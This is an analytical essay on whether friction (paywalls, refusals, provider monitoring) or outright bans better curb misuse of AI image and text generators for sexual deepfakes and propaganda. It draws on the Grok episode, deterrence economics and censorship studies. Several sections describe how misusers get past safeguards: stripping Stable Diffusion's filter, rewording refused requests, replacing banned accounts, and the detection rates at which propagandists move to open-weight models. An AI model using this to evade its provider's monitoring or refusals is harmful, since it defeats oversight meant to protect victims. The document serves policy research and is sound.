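# Friction versus prohibition as ways to limit the misuse of image and text generators

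## What counts as friction and what counts as prohibition

Image generators and text generators are AI programs that turn a short instruction or an uploaded photograph into pictures, video or prose. Some people use them to make fake sexual pictures of classmates and celebrities, sexual images of children, political propaganda or fraudulent messages. Companies and governments have two broad ways to limit this: friction, which makes misuse more expensive and inconvenient, and prohibition, which outlaws a tool, a site or a use. Which of the two reduces misuse more is still disputed.

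A dispute in January 2026 involved both friction and prohibition. For some weeks, users of Elon Musk's social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot his company xAI runs there, to undress women in photographs, and Grok had been posting the results in public. On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. Most users lost the feature, and those who kept it had a credit card on file, so investigators could in theory trace them, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Three days later Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, called this "monetising abuse" and promised a law against supplying tools designed to make such images (*Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, Kendall, 2026).

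### Where one shades into the other

Friction is anything that makes misuse harder but not impossible by requiring more money, time, skill or exposure. Examples include a subscription fee, a login, and a refusal that the user has to get around by rewording the request. A real-name requirement is also friction, even if the service is free, because it exposes the user to the risk of getting caught. Prohibition is a rule that forbids a tool, site, model or use outright, backed by a penalty or by removal.

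Most bans can be evaded, though. In *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on the day of the paywall, Kendall reminded xAI that British law includes a power to block a service in the UK. If the regulator had used it against X, anyone with a VPN, which routes traffic through another place and often hides the user's country, could still have got in. A ban that people can get round with some effort or expense is a porous ban, and in practice it works as friction, much as the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes Chinese internet censorship as a tax on information. A porous ban adds to that friction a penalty for somebody and a public declaration that the thing is wrong.

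The same rule can be a prohibition for one person and friction for another. Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a generator of fake intimate images, with up to three years in prison. The offence covers programs, electronic information and services, but not simply having or opening the tool. For a teenager looking for a nudifier (a website or app that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude), the only effect of section 99 is therefore that a site has gone or the search takes longer. Section 72 goes further for generators of child sexual abuse material by making possession an offence too, with a maximum sentence of five years, but ministers had not yet brought it into force by July.

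Section 99 also gives suppliers a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the EU's ban similarly bars providers from marketing such systems without adequate technical safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. For a general-purpose image generator, these prohibitions are therefore largely requirements to add friction.

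### Hosted and open-weight models

A provider can add friction only where it keeps control of the model. A hosted model, such as Grok, ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse a request, log it, charge for it or close the user's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) and run or alter them outside the developer's control. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, could switch off the safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

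Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model by training it further on new examples, such as thirty photographs of one actress. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a count of almost 35,000 fine-tuned "deepfake" variants on public sites, most of them sexual. Prohibition, like friction, works differently for hosted services and open-weight models. A provider can obey an order by turning off a hosted service, but an order against an open-weight model only stops new downloads from sites that comply, and copies people have already downloaded keep working.

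### The chain from developer to user

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind fake intimate images into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors. A shorter list is enough to show where a barrier can go.

The chain begins with the developer, who chooses the training data and, for a hosted model, which requests it refuses. OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image model DALL-E 2 so that the model would be bad at making them. Model-sharing sites, such as Civitai and Hugging Face, come next. People post fine-tuned models there for others to download. In April 2025 Civitai banned models of real people's likenesses. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite.

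Apps and websites put a simple interface over a model, and one model can serve several of them. Grok's paywall closed the chatbot on X to free users, but journalists found that they could still reach the same capability without paying through the grok.com website and the mobile app. Nudifiers also depend on ordinary companies. In an audit of 85 nudifier sites that Ding and colleagues cite, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Any of these companies can create a barrier by withdrawing its services.

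Payment companies can also add friction. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop serving sellers of tools that make fake nude images of real people. They also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about search results that led to these tools. People can also get the tools through app stores. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a photographed woman, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage.

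Further along the chain, a social platform can remove a picture that has already been made. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to do so after a report, and the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out the same limit. Legislators have mostly aimed at the individual user, at the end of the chain. Of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies or developers. A 2024 article on the World Economic Forum's website described the chain from the misuser's side as the "perverse customer journey" and proposed adding friction along it.

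Where to put the barrier is partly a question of who else runs into it. Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh this, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is the product of two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

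If the product of the value ratio and the targetedness ratio is above 1, the barrier prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. Suppose about one request in a thousand is a misuse, a misuse does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, and a filter blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of everything else. The value ratio is about 0.1 and the targetedness ratio is 40, so the product is about 4 and the filter is worth having. Nobody has real numbers for most of these terms, but the formula explains why a ban is easier to justify for a nudifier, which has almost no legitimate use, than for a chatbot.

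### The misuses, and why one of them supplies the numbers

Most of the measured evidence concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which here means AI-made sexual images or video of real people who did not agree to it. Child sexual abuse material overlaps with NCII but raises different problems. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, note that consent is never in question with a child, so software can check pictures against police databases of known illegal images, but a picture of an adult does not show whether she consented. The other two misuses are propaganda, which language models can produce cheaply and in volume, and fraud text, especially spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a chosen victim while posing as someone trustworthy.

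Outside researchers can measure non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because it has dedicated programs and websites. Ding and Suresh report about 200 nudifier programs and more than 50 websites devoted to showing the results, and researchers can track visits, downloads and advertisements for all of them. Fraud text is harder to measure because it comes from general-purpose tools whose logs belong to the provider. Anderljung and Hazell also observe that a phishing message is hard to tell from a marketing email, even on inspection. Propaganda is hard to measure for much the same reasons. Few independent researchers can collect child abuse material, because it is illegal to possess. Lessons from NCII may therefore not transfer to text, where the misuser rarely needs a dedicated site that someone could close.

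### What a barrier might reduce

Even for NCII, "it worked" can mean several things. The easiest to measure is use of the barred tool, such as visits to a blocked site or pictures from a restricted chatbot. But that is a poor guide to total misuse, since people can switch to a rival tool (substitution). During the Grok episode, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted what the chatbot posted on X over 24 hours. According to Nolan, Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, against an average of 79 on the five other leading sites. If the paywall had sent even a modest share of those users elsewhere, the rivals' figures should have jumped. Without an equivalent count afterwards, a drop in Grok's own output would not show whether misuse fell or moved to other tools. Counts of public posts also miss the pictures that people make and keep, which nobody outside the companies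 sees.

Harm to victims can change independently of both. Grok put its pictures in the comments on X, where the woman and everyone she knew could find them, whereas a picture on a stranger's laptop may never reach her. A barrier that pushed the same number of images off X and into obscure apps might therefore still spare people considerable harm. Many of the older tools stamp their output as fake, but this may not reduce the harm. Ding and Suresh report that labelling sexual deepfakes as fictional did not make people in one study think them less wrong. Women also withdraw from online life for fear of being depicted, and Ding and colleagues cite schools in Australia and South Korea that now let pupils take their photographs out of the yearbook. Pupils would not necessarily put their photographs back if fewer fake images were made.

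### Who wants which, and why

People who favour friction tend to assume that nobody can eradicate misuse. Anderljung and Hazell argue, in the case of AI-designed toxins, that reducing the number of people able to do harm is still worth something, even if some rogue actors could get round a restriction by training their own models. The argument also applies to fake images if most misusers are casual, but it is much weaker if a determined few do most of the damage. Anderljung and Hazell do not oppose all bans, and they name DeepNude, an early nudifier, as the sort of capability it would be better not to have.

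People who want bans consider a price the wrong kind of barrier because it implies that abuse is acceptable from anyone who pays. Kendall told Parliament that the Grok paywall was an insult to victims, and the prime minister's spokesperson said it had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". A fee also gives the company a reason to keep the customer. The paywall drew practical objections too. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder doubted that card details would identify offenders, because people can easily use false information and temporary payment methods.

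Others would punish people who misuse the tools and leave the tools themselves alone. An opinion piece on the British site UnHerd in January 2026 argued that existing law was enough, and that blocking X would not prevent a single deepfake but would drive users to VPNs and deprive the police of data they could have used to find abusers. The piece was right that the law already covered sharing intimate images without consent, but not quite right about making them. The offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, in Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect only on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Musk also emphasised individual responsibility, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

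Prosecution places a burden on victims. St. Clair complained that the paywall left victims to go to the police and the police to track people down. Ding and Suresh write that many survivors are unwilling to report, or lack the money and strength for a long legal process, while the tools keep producing new images. Ding and colleagues conclude that punishing individuals alone will not prevent abuse at scale.

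Better data could settle only part of this dispute. Kendall's objection to a paywall would stand even if the paywall had cut Grok's output by 90%, because it concerns what a society is willing to put on sale. But the claim that a ban "will not prevent a single deepfake" is a prediction about what people do when a tool they want becomes harder to reach, and it is wrong if even a few of them give up.

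## How a barrier changes the choice to misuse a tool

Whether people give up when a tool becomes harder to reach depends on how much they want the result and what else they could use. Economists usually model this choice with a theory from the study of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, criminals want much the same things as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts from crime.

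For someone thinking of misusing a generator, four quantities matter:

- v is the value of success to that person, for example having the fake picture or getting a thousand posts online.
- c(j) is what tool j costs them in money and effort.
- p(j) is the chance that someone catches them using tool j.
- F(j) is the penalty if that happens, which could be prison, a closed account or their parents finding out.

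The person uses tool j if v − c(j) − p(j)F(j) is positive and larger than it is for any other available tool. If it isn't positive for any tool, they give up.

Barriers affect different parts of this choice. A subscription fee raises c, the money and effort misuse takes, and so does a refusal, because rewording the request takes time. A card on file raises p, the chance of being caught. A new criminal offence raises F, the penalty, but that makes no difference to someone who has no chance of being caught. Removing a tool eliminates the option, while a ban that users can get around only raises c, since they have to set up a VPN or find a copy elsewhere.

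Allowing for substitution, the net effect of a barrier is:

Net fall in misuse = fall in use of the barred tool × (1 − share of the leavers who move elsewhere)

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people want to make fake nudes of people they know. Of these, 700 are idly curious and value success at 5, 250 value it at 40, and 50 are determined and value it at 500. The units could be dollars, with effort converted into money. They all use tool A, which costs 1. A government can either raise A's cost to 10, say by requiring a paid account, or remove A. The only substitute is tool B, and for now nobody gets caught.

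| Cost of B | Misusers left if A's cost rises to 10 | Misusers left if A disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, all on B | 1,000, all on B |
| 20 | 300, all on A | 300, all on B |
| 50 | 300, all on A | 50, all on B |

When B costs 2, neither raising A's price nor removing A reduces total use, because even the idly curious will pay 2 for something they value at 5. A's own statistics would look good because its use would fall from 1,000 to zero, but all 1,000 users would have moved to B. When B costs 20, the 700 curious users give up under either policy. The other 300 pay the higher price if A is still available and switch to B if it isn't. Removing A works better than raising its price only when B costs 50, because the middle group would pay 10 for A but not 50 for B.

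The result depends on the cheapest remaining route. After the price rise, that route costs 10 or whatever B costs, whichever is lower. After A is removed, it costs whatever B costs. Removing A therefore works better than raising its price only if B costs more than A's raised price and some people value success at an amount between the two. Barriers on B also make a ban on A more effective. With A gone, raising B's cost from 20 to 50 stops another 250 misusers, but with A still available at 10, it stops none.

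The price rise and the removal of A both leave 300 misusers, but the outcomes are not equally good. The price rise leaves those people on A, whose provider may hold their prompts, pictures and card details, while removal leaves them on B, which may keep nothing. Removing A therefore loses any such records and lowers p for the people who wanted the result most. The records help only if they identify someone, and Ajder doubted that Grok's card details would.

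The example also measures the number of misusers rather than the harm they do. Cutting that number from 1,000 to 300 may reduce harm by less than 70% if the 50 determined users make most of the pictures.

### How many people move elsewhere

Competition economists measure the same share when two companies want to merge. They call it the diversion ratio, the fraction of customers leaving one product who switch to a particular rival. The simplest estimate divides the rise in the rival's sales by the fall in the first product's sales. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, show that a product has no single diversion ratio, because a small price rise loses only the customers who were just willing to buy, while removing the product also loses those who would have paid far more. In their analysis of car-market data, estimates based on removal put the share of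 people who would buy nothing around 30% lower than estimates based on small price rises.

Likewise, with B at 20 in the example, none of the 700 people who leave A after the price rise go to B, but 300 of the 1,000 who lose A in a ban do. The net fall in misuse is 700 people either way (700 × 1 after the price rise and 1,000 × 0.7 after the ban). A researcher who measured zero diversion after the price rise and used it to predict the effect of a ban would wrongly expect all misuse to stop.

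Criminologists look for the same movement and call it displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder in particular situations, and found that crime moved in only about a quarter of their observations. About as often, the benefit spread to places or crimes that the project had not targeted. Where crime did move, the amount was on average smaller than the amount prevented. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) attributes this partly to the many offenders who give up when they lose an easy target instead of looking for another.

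This gives some support for friction, but it may not apply well to websites. A burglar who finds a new fence around an industrial estate has to travel somewhere else and learn a new area, which takes time and effort. Someone who runs into a paywall can type another search. Studies of age checks and piracy blocks are a closer comparison, because their users could also switch sites in seconds.

### Certainty against severity

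Now suppose that A's provider keeps logs that give each user a 2% chance of a penalty worth 300. The expected penalty is 6, which is more than the 5 that each of the 700 curious users would gain from success. These users drop out even if A charges no fee, provided that B is not worth using for them either.

The formula depends only on the product of p, the chance of conviction, and F, the punishment, so a 2% chance of 300 counts the same as a 0.2% chance of 3,000. Becker worked out that if people behaved this way, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very harshly, because police and courts cost money. But people with experience of the courts generally thought that the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment. Becker pointed out that this implies offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range. When the product is the same, they prefer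 a small chance of a severe punishment to a larger chance of a mild one.

Later evidence mostly agrees with the judges. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews it and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people, and that the severity of what follows does much less. Some of the studies Nagin finds most convincing look at sudden jumps in severity:

- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for felons who committed gun crimes. Researchers found no apparent effect on gun homicides.
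- In Florida, offenders face much tougher courts from the day they turn 18. Their offending fell by an amount too small to tell apart from zero.
- A national survey found that young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults. They did not report clearly less crime.
- California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one.

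When police in one randomised experiment roughly doubled their patrols at crime hot spots, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's earlier work, describes the certainty of being caught as a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment.

A certain punishment must still be unpleasant to deter people. In another experiment that Nagin discusses, people with unpaid court fines paid when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay. Friends, family and employers may also react badly to an arrest whatever the sentence, and Nagin suggests that this is one reason certainty matters more than severity.

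For a teenager with a nudifier, that informal part is probably most of F. Being known at school as the boy who did it is likely to matter more to him than the difference between a two-year and a three-year maximum sentence, which he has probably never looked up. So a barrier that makes exposure more likely, such as an account in his own name, should deter him more than a longer sentence would. He has to know about the barrier, though, because a log that nobody knows about might help the police but won't deter anyone. Nagin attributes most of the deterrent effect of policing to officers whose visible presence prevents crimes, and much less to officers who make arrests afterwards. The nearest equivalent on a hosted model would be a notice, shown when the user makes a request, that the service has recorded it under their name.

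When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply but fraud changed much less. Making pictures alone at home seems more like fraud than robbery, so policing may have less effect on it.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Closing someone's account combines a fairly high chance of punishment (p) with a very small penalty (F) if they can open another one in a few minutes. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates whether using a language model for political propaganda saves money compared with paying people to write posts, and whether a provider could cancel that saving by monitoring its users.

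Musser started with the human writers. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Drawing at random from those ranges gives an average cost of 44 cents a post. With a language model, the same workers review drafts and throw away the bad ones. If w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, a the speed-up from reviewing instead of writing, m the model's fee per draft and r the share of drafts that are usable, the model is worth using when:

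(w ÷ (a × L) + m) ÷ r < w ÷ L

The left side is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable. The right side is the cost of writing one post by hand. Musser assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing, a range taken from studies of programmers. At the middle of every range, a handwritten post costs about 36 cents, and generating and reviewing a draft costs about 7 cents, including 1 cent for the model's fee. A usable post made with the model then costs about 28 cents if one draft in four is usable, and about 9 cents if three in four are.

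The model starts to save the propagandist money when only about 25% of its output is usable, averaged over all the random draws (95% range 12% to 51%). At 75% usable, the propagandist saves about $3 million over 10 million posts (range $430,000 to $9.4 million), or roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them without the model. Several governments had already posted on that scale. Musser estimates from Twitter's disclosures that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets.

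Musser then added monitoring to the analysis, giving each draft some chance of detection. After each detection, a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to set up a new account, which costs the propagandist about $7 on average. If the only alternative is to go back to human writers, monitoring has to detect about one draft in 25 before the propagandist gives up on the model. Detecting fewer than about one in a thousand makes almost no difference.

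Suppose the propagandist can download an open-weight model that produces usable text 90% as often as the hosted one, and both do so more than half the time. Detecting one draft in 500 is then enough to make them switch to the open model, but switching costs them under $250,000 over 10 million posts. Better monitoring of the hosted model has no further effect on them, because they have already left it. As in the worked example, a barrier on A can't leave a misuser worse off than switching to B would.

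Another of Musser's figures fits badly with this. For a closer pair of models, whose output is usable 75% and 70% of the time, the paper gives a maximum cost of $740,000, with a range from $44,000 to $3 million. A closer substitute should lower the maximum, and Musser's own formula with average values gives about $100,000. All three figures are far below the $3 million saving.

Unlike monitoring, refusals in this model lower r, the share of usable drafts. Musser concludes that they have the same weakness as monitoring and are mainly useful when no rival open model exists or when propagandists are slow to switch.

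The effect of friction also depends on the size of the operation. Musser supposed that a propagandist could spend $600 to fine-tune an open model until 85% of its output was usable. Compared with using an equally good hosted model whose provider detected one draft in a thousand, this would pay off only above about 130,000 posts. A smaller campaign would stay on the hosted model and accept the monitoring, so friction at the provider would still affect it. Training a new model from scratch, at an assumed $4.6 million, would make sense only above about 410 million posts.

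### After the prices of 2023

Musser's estimates use 2023 prices, when OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about a quarter of a cent for a forty-token post. Cheaper text would not change the result much, because in the middle case the model's fee was only about a seventh of the cost of reviewing a draft, and wages were the rest. Better open-weight models matter more. As they approach the quality of hosted models, the most that monitoring can cost a large propagandist falls towards zero.

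Propaganda operators have also moved toward open-weight models. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) describes how small ones can run on ordinary hardware, with no provider to oversee them. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) finds that the texts of CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that spreads pro-Russian stories, most likely came from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family. A provider cannot stop an operation that runs such models itself by closing its account.

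The human reviewer may also no longer be necessary. In Musser's model, removing people cuts the average cost of a post from 44 cents to about 1 cent. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes campaigns in which AI writes thousands of distinct messages at negligible cost and real volunteers post them from their own accounts. If text costs almost nothing from any source, a barrier on the generator can do very little. The remaining costs are in distribution, and Musser warned that maintaining a large network of fake accounts is often more expensive than writing the posts. Friction may therefore limit propaganda better on social platforms, when someone opens an account or posts in bulk.

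### Where people do not calculate

Musser was not sure that propagandists minimise costs. Deepfake video remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, which suggests that technical difficulty put people off more than a cost model would predict. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because someone had pasted its output without reading it. By Musser's estimates, even fairly small campaigns would have saved money with a fine-tuned open model, but these operators seem to have used what was convenient. Such operators might give up after one refusal or one closed account, in which case the model underestimates the effect of friction.

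The formula probably also underestimates friction for impulsive misuse, because it treats v as fixed. A boy who is angry with his ex-girlfriend at midnight may want the picture much less by the morning. A free service that made him wait a day might stop him, and so might a ban that made him search for an hour. For habitual misuse, the direction of the error is less clear. Someone used to one app may not bother to look for another when it goes, even if there is one just as cheap, but someone who does look may find a better tool. The direction is also unclear for misuse out of curiosity, because a refusal could bore one user and strike another as a puzzle to solve.

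A barrier can also change what people think of the act. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late arrivals at those centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice the earlier number, but did not change noticeably at the four centres without a fine. When the fine ended, late arrivals stayed at the higher level.

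Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, they did not know what the centre might do if they were late too often, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. They learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels. In the model's terms, c went up a little and the F that parents had imagined went down a lot. Another common reading is that paying removed the guilt, which would be a rise in v.

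Kendall's objection to the Grok paywall rests on a similar worry. Some users who pay a subscription fee may feel less ashamed of generating undressed images of strangers, and removing the fee later would not necessarily bring the shame back. A ban could push v the other way by marking the act as wrong, at least among people who care what others think.

The day-care result may not generalise, though. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have kept parents on time. Later online survey experiments put people in the parents' position and found the opposite effect. A fine made them less willing to be late, and they went back to their old behaviour when it ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what parents actually did, but the experiments also covered income tax reporting, where fines again reduced non-compliance.

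## What internet censorship shows about small obstacles

Internet censorship offers closer evidence than the example of late parents of how a person alone with a search engine responds to small obstacles. Governments that censor the internet have put such obstacles in front of hundreds of millions of users, and researchers have measured how many people got around them. Much of what these governments blocked was legitimate, including news, encyclopaedias and friends' photographs. If an obstacle kept people away from it, that is evidence of how people respond to inconvenience, but it doesn't justify the obstacle.

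### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts asks why governments bother to block websites that people can still reach with a VPN. Roberts sorts the methods of censorship into three kinds:

- Fear is the threat of punishment for saying or reading the wrong thing. The Chinese government uses it mainly against journalists, activists and people with large followings.
- Friction makes information slower, dearer or more awkward to get. The standard example is the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites such as Google and Facebook for users in China. Deleting posts and reordering search results also count.
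- Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), Roberts put the output of China's paid government commenters at about 448 million distracting posts a year.

In the cost model of misuse, fear raises the chance (p) and size (F) of a penalty, and friction raises the money and effort required (c). Flooding mostly works by making the alternatives easier to read.

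Roberts calls friction a tax because anyone who cares enough can get past it by spending money, time or effort. How well it discourages people depends on how readily they give up when access gets harder. Roberts argues that people give up easily on most political information, since they are busy and have other things to look at. They are much less likely to give up in a crisis. VPN downloads jumped in the days after a chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, and also after a sudden block on Instagram in 2014. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) examines the Instagram block in detail.

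Roberts gives several reasons why a regime might prefer a porous block to a complete one. Fear works only if people know what is forbidden, so the censor has to tell them, and people who notice censorship tend to get angry. A page that loads slowly, by contrast, could just be a bad connection. A sealed internet would also damage trade and research. In an American Chamber of Commerce survey that Roberts cites, 71% of US companies operating in China said that blocked websites hurt their business. Roberts told Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that North Korea can cut itself off because it has few economic ties to lose. Finally, the firewall separates a small, sceptical, educated class from the public it would need to have much political influence, and the few people who get through are easier to watch.

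The Chinese government could probably block more VPNs than it does. During the national legislature's annual meeting in March, it cuts off some of the cheaper services, then lets them work again. A company that runs an image generator also has to make allowances for its ordinary customers.

### How many people get past the firewall

The best-known figures come from a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. About 60% had used the internet, and 52% of those users knew that the firewall existed and that there were ways round it. That is about 31% of all respondents. Only 5% of respondents had ever got past the firewall, or roughly one in six of those who knew about it.

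Many survey respondents who knew about circumvention but had never tried it said that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too bothersome. Very few said that they were afraid. Those who did get around the firewall were younger, richer and better educated, and more likely to have travelled abroad or to work for a foreign company. Roberts therefore describes the firewall as a regressive tax.

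People may not tell a surveyor the truth about VPNs, but Twitter data also suggest that few people in China get around the blocks. Roberts reports that about as many regular users had posts tagged with a location in China, where Twitter was blocked, as in Hong Kong, where it was not, even though China had around 100 times as many people online. Some of the difference in the rate of use has other causes. Users in China may hide their location more often, and they have Weibo, a similar domestic service, though it would probably be less popular if Twitter were available.

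Weekend staffing comes closer to isolating the effect of friction. Fewer moderators work at weekends in China, so sensitive posts written on a Friday stay up longer than others. Online discussion of sensitive events that happen at a weekend also lasts longer. The rules are the same all week, and only the speed at which posts become hard to find changes.

### Removing the obstacle

People who don't circumvent the firewall may be deterred by it, or they may not want foreign news. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by removing the obstacle. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already used a circumvention tool. About two-thirds of the others, chosen at random, received a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market. It normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to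 set up, and ran automatically afterward. The researchers could log the foreign sites the students visited, under anonymous ID numbers.

Only 55% of the students who received the circumvention tool and nothing else activated it, despite repeated reminders. The researchers also gave 100 students a free account with a Chinese video-streaming service, and 86% of them activated it within a week. Students who used the circumvention tool actively spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news sites. Some may have come across political news on social media, where encryption prevented the researchers from seeing which pages they visited.

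Another group of students received the tool along with four months of encouragement. In the first two months, newsletters describing blocked news outlets had no visible effect on reading. In the next two months, students could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool then began reading the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

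The encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped, spending 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students who had received only the tool. These averages count students who never activated the tool as zero. The difference is about a quarter of the roughly 13 minutes that paying subscribers in the United States averaged. The encouraged students also read much more when a big censored story broke, such as the Panama Papers leak about offshore wealth. When the free subscription to the tool ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it at a discounted $4.50 a month, while under 1% of the students who had never had the tool bought it.

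Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news until they tried it, although they accept that habit could explain some of the change. Their sample was also unusual, consisting of elite students in a capital city. Even so, for most of the students, v (the value of reading foreign news) was so low that removing almost every obstacle to reading it made no difference. The 95% of urban residents not counted in the 5% figure therefore include many people whom the firewall did not need to stop.

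### A block on a site people already used

Ukraine is a better test of friction because the people affected already used the blocked site. In May 2017 the government ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian equivalent of Facebook and one of the most popular social networks in Ukraine, to defend against Russian propaganda and surveillance. Ordinary users faced no penalty and could legally get round the block with a VPN.

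Golovchenko (2022) measured the effect in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* by comparing users in Crimea with users living up to 50 kilometres north of its border. The block did not apply in Crimea because Russia had occupied it, and posting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the ban. Golovchenko reports in a 2021 post on The Journal of Politics blog that at least 90% of users on the blocked side were still logging on at least a month later. But they posted far less than before, even though the VPN added only a few seconds to each login.

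Pro-Russian users cut their posting at least as much as pro-Ukrainian ones, and so did people with many contacts in Russia. These users had the strongest reasons to resist, because the measure was aimed at their own side during a war. Golovchenko concludes that ease of access mattered more than political attitudes.

Dek, Kononova and Marchenko (2019), in *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, followed more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles over a longer period. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019), these profiles produced about 101,000 posts a day before the ban and 38,000 on average afterwards, and the total fell by another 10,000 from April 2018. The typical user went from one post every four days to one every ten, and accounts that posted about ideological issues went from four posts a day to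 1.6. Both rates fell by 60%, which fits Golovchenko's finding that commitment made little difference to how users responded.

Committed users were less likely to leave altogether. About two-thirds of private accounts stopped posting, but only 39 of the 467 ideological accounts did. Reposts from ideological groups stayed about the same, even though the network had lost two-thirds of its users. Most pro-Ukrainian groups had gone, so the people who remained saw a more one-sided picture. The ban greatly reduced the audience for Russian propaganda on VKontakte, but had much less effect on the few people most involved in spreading it.

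Golovchenko thinks a ban like this works only if it slows access in practice, a similar service is still open, and the public already knows the banned one well. The last condition presumably matters because a ban on an obscure site would advertise it. Ukrainians had other services to use, and searches for Facebook and Telegram surged when the block began.

### When the source itself disappears

When an internet provider blocks a site, the site keeps running, and people may still be able to reach it through a VPN. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, YouTube removed Russian state-affiliated channels worldwide, so a VPN could not restore access. *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) reports comment counts for 40 Russian-language channels. Daily comments on the banned channels fell from 12,517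 in the ten days before the ban to 23 in the ten days after it. On similar pro-Kremlin channels that YouTube had left alone, daily comments rose from 1,199 in a period before the invasion to 2,513.

Dividing the rise by the fall gives a rough diversion ratio of 10%. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers tracked only ten of the surviving pro-Kremlin channels and no other platforms. It could be lower, because the war itself may have brought some of the extra comments. Golovchenko and colleagues do not estimate the net effect, though they think the ban probably disrupted pro-Kremlin activity on YouTube overall.

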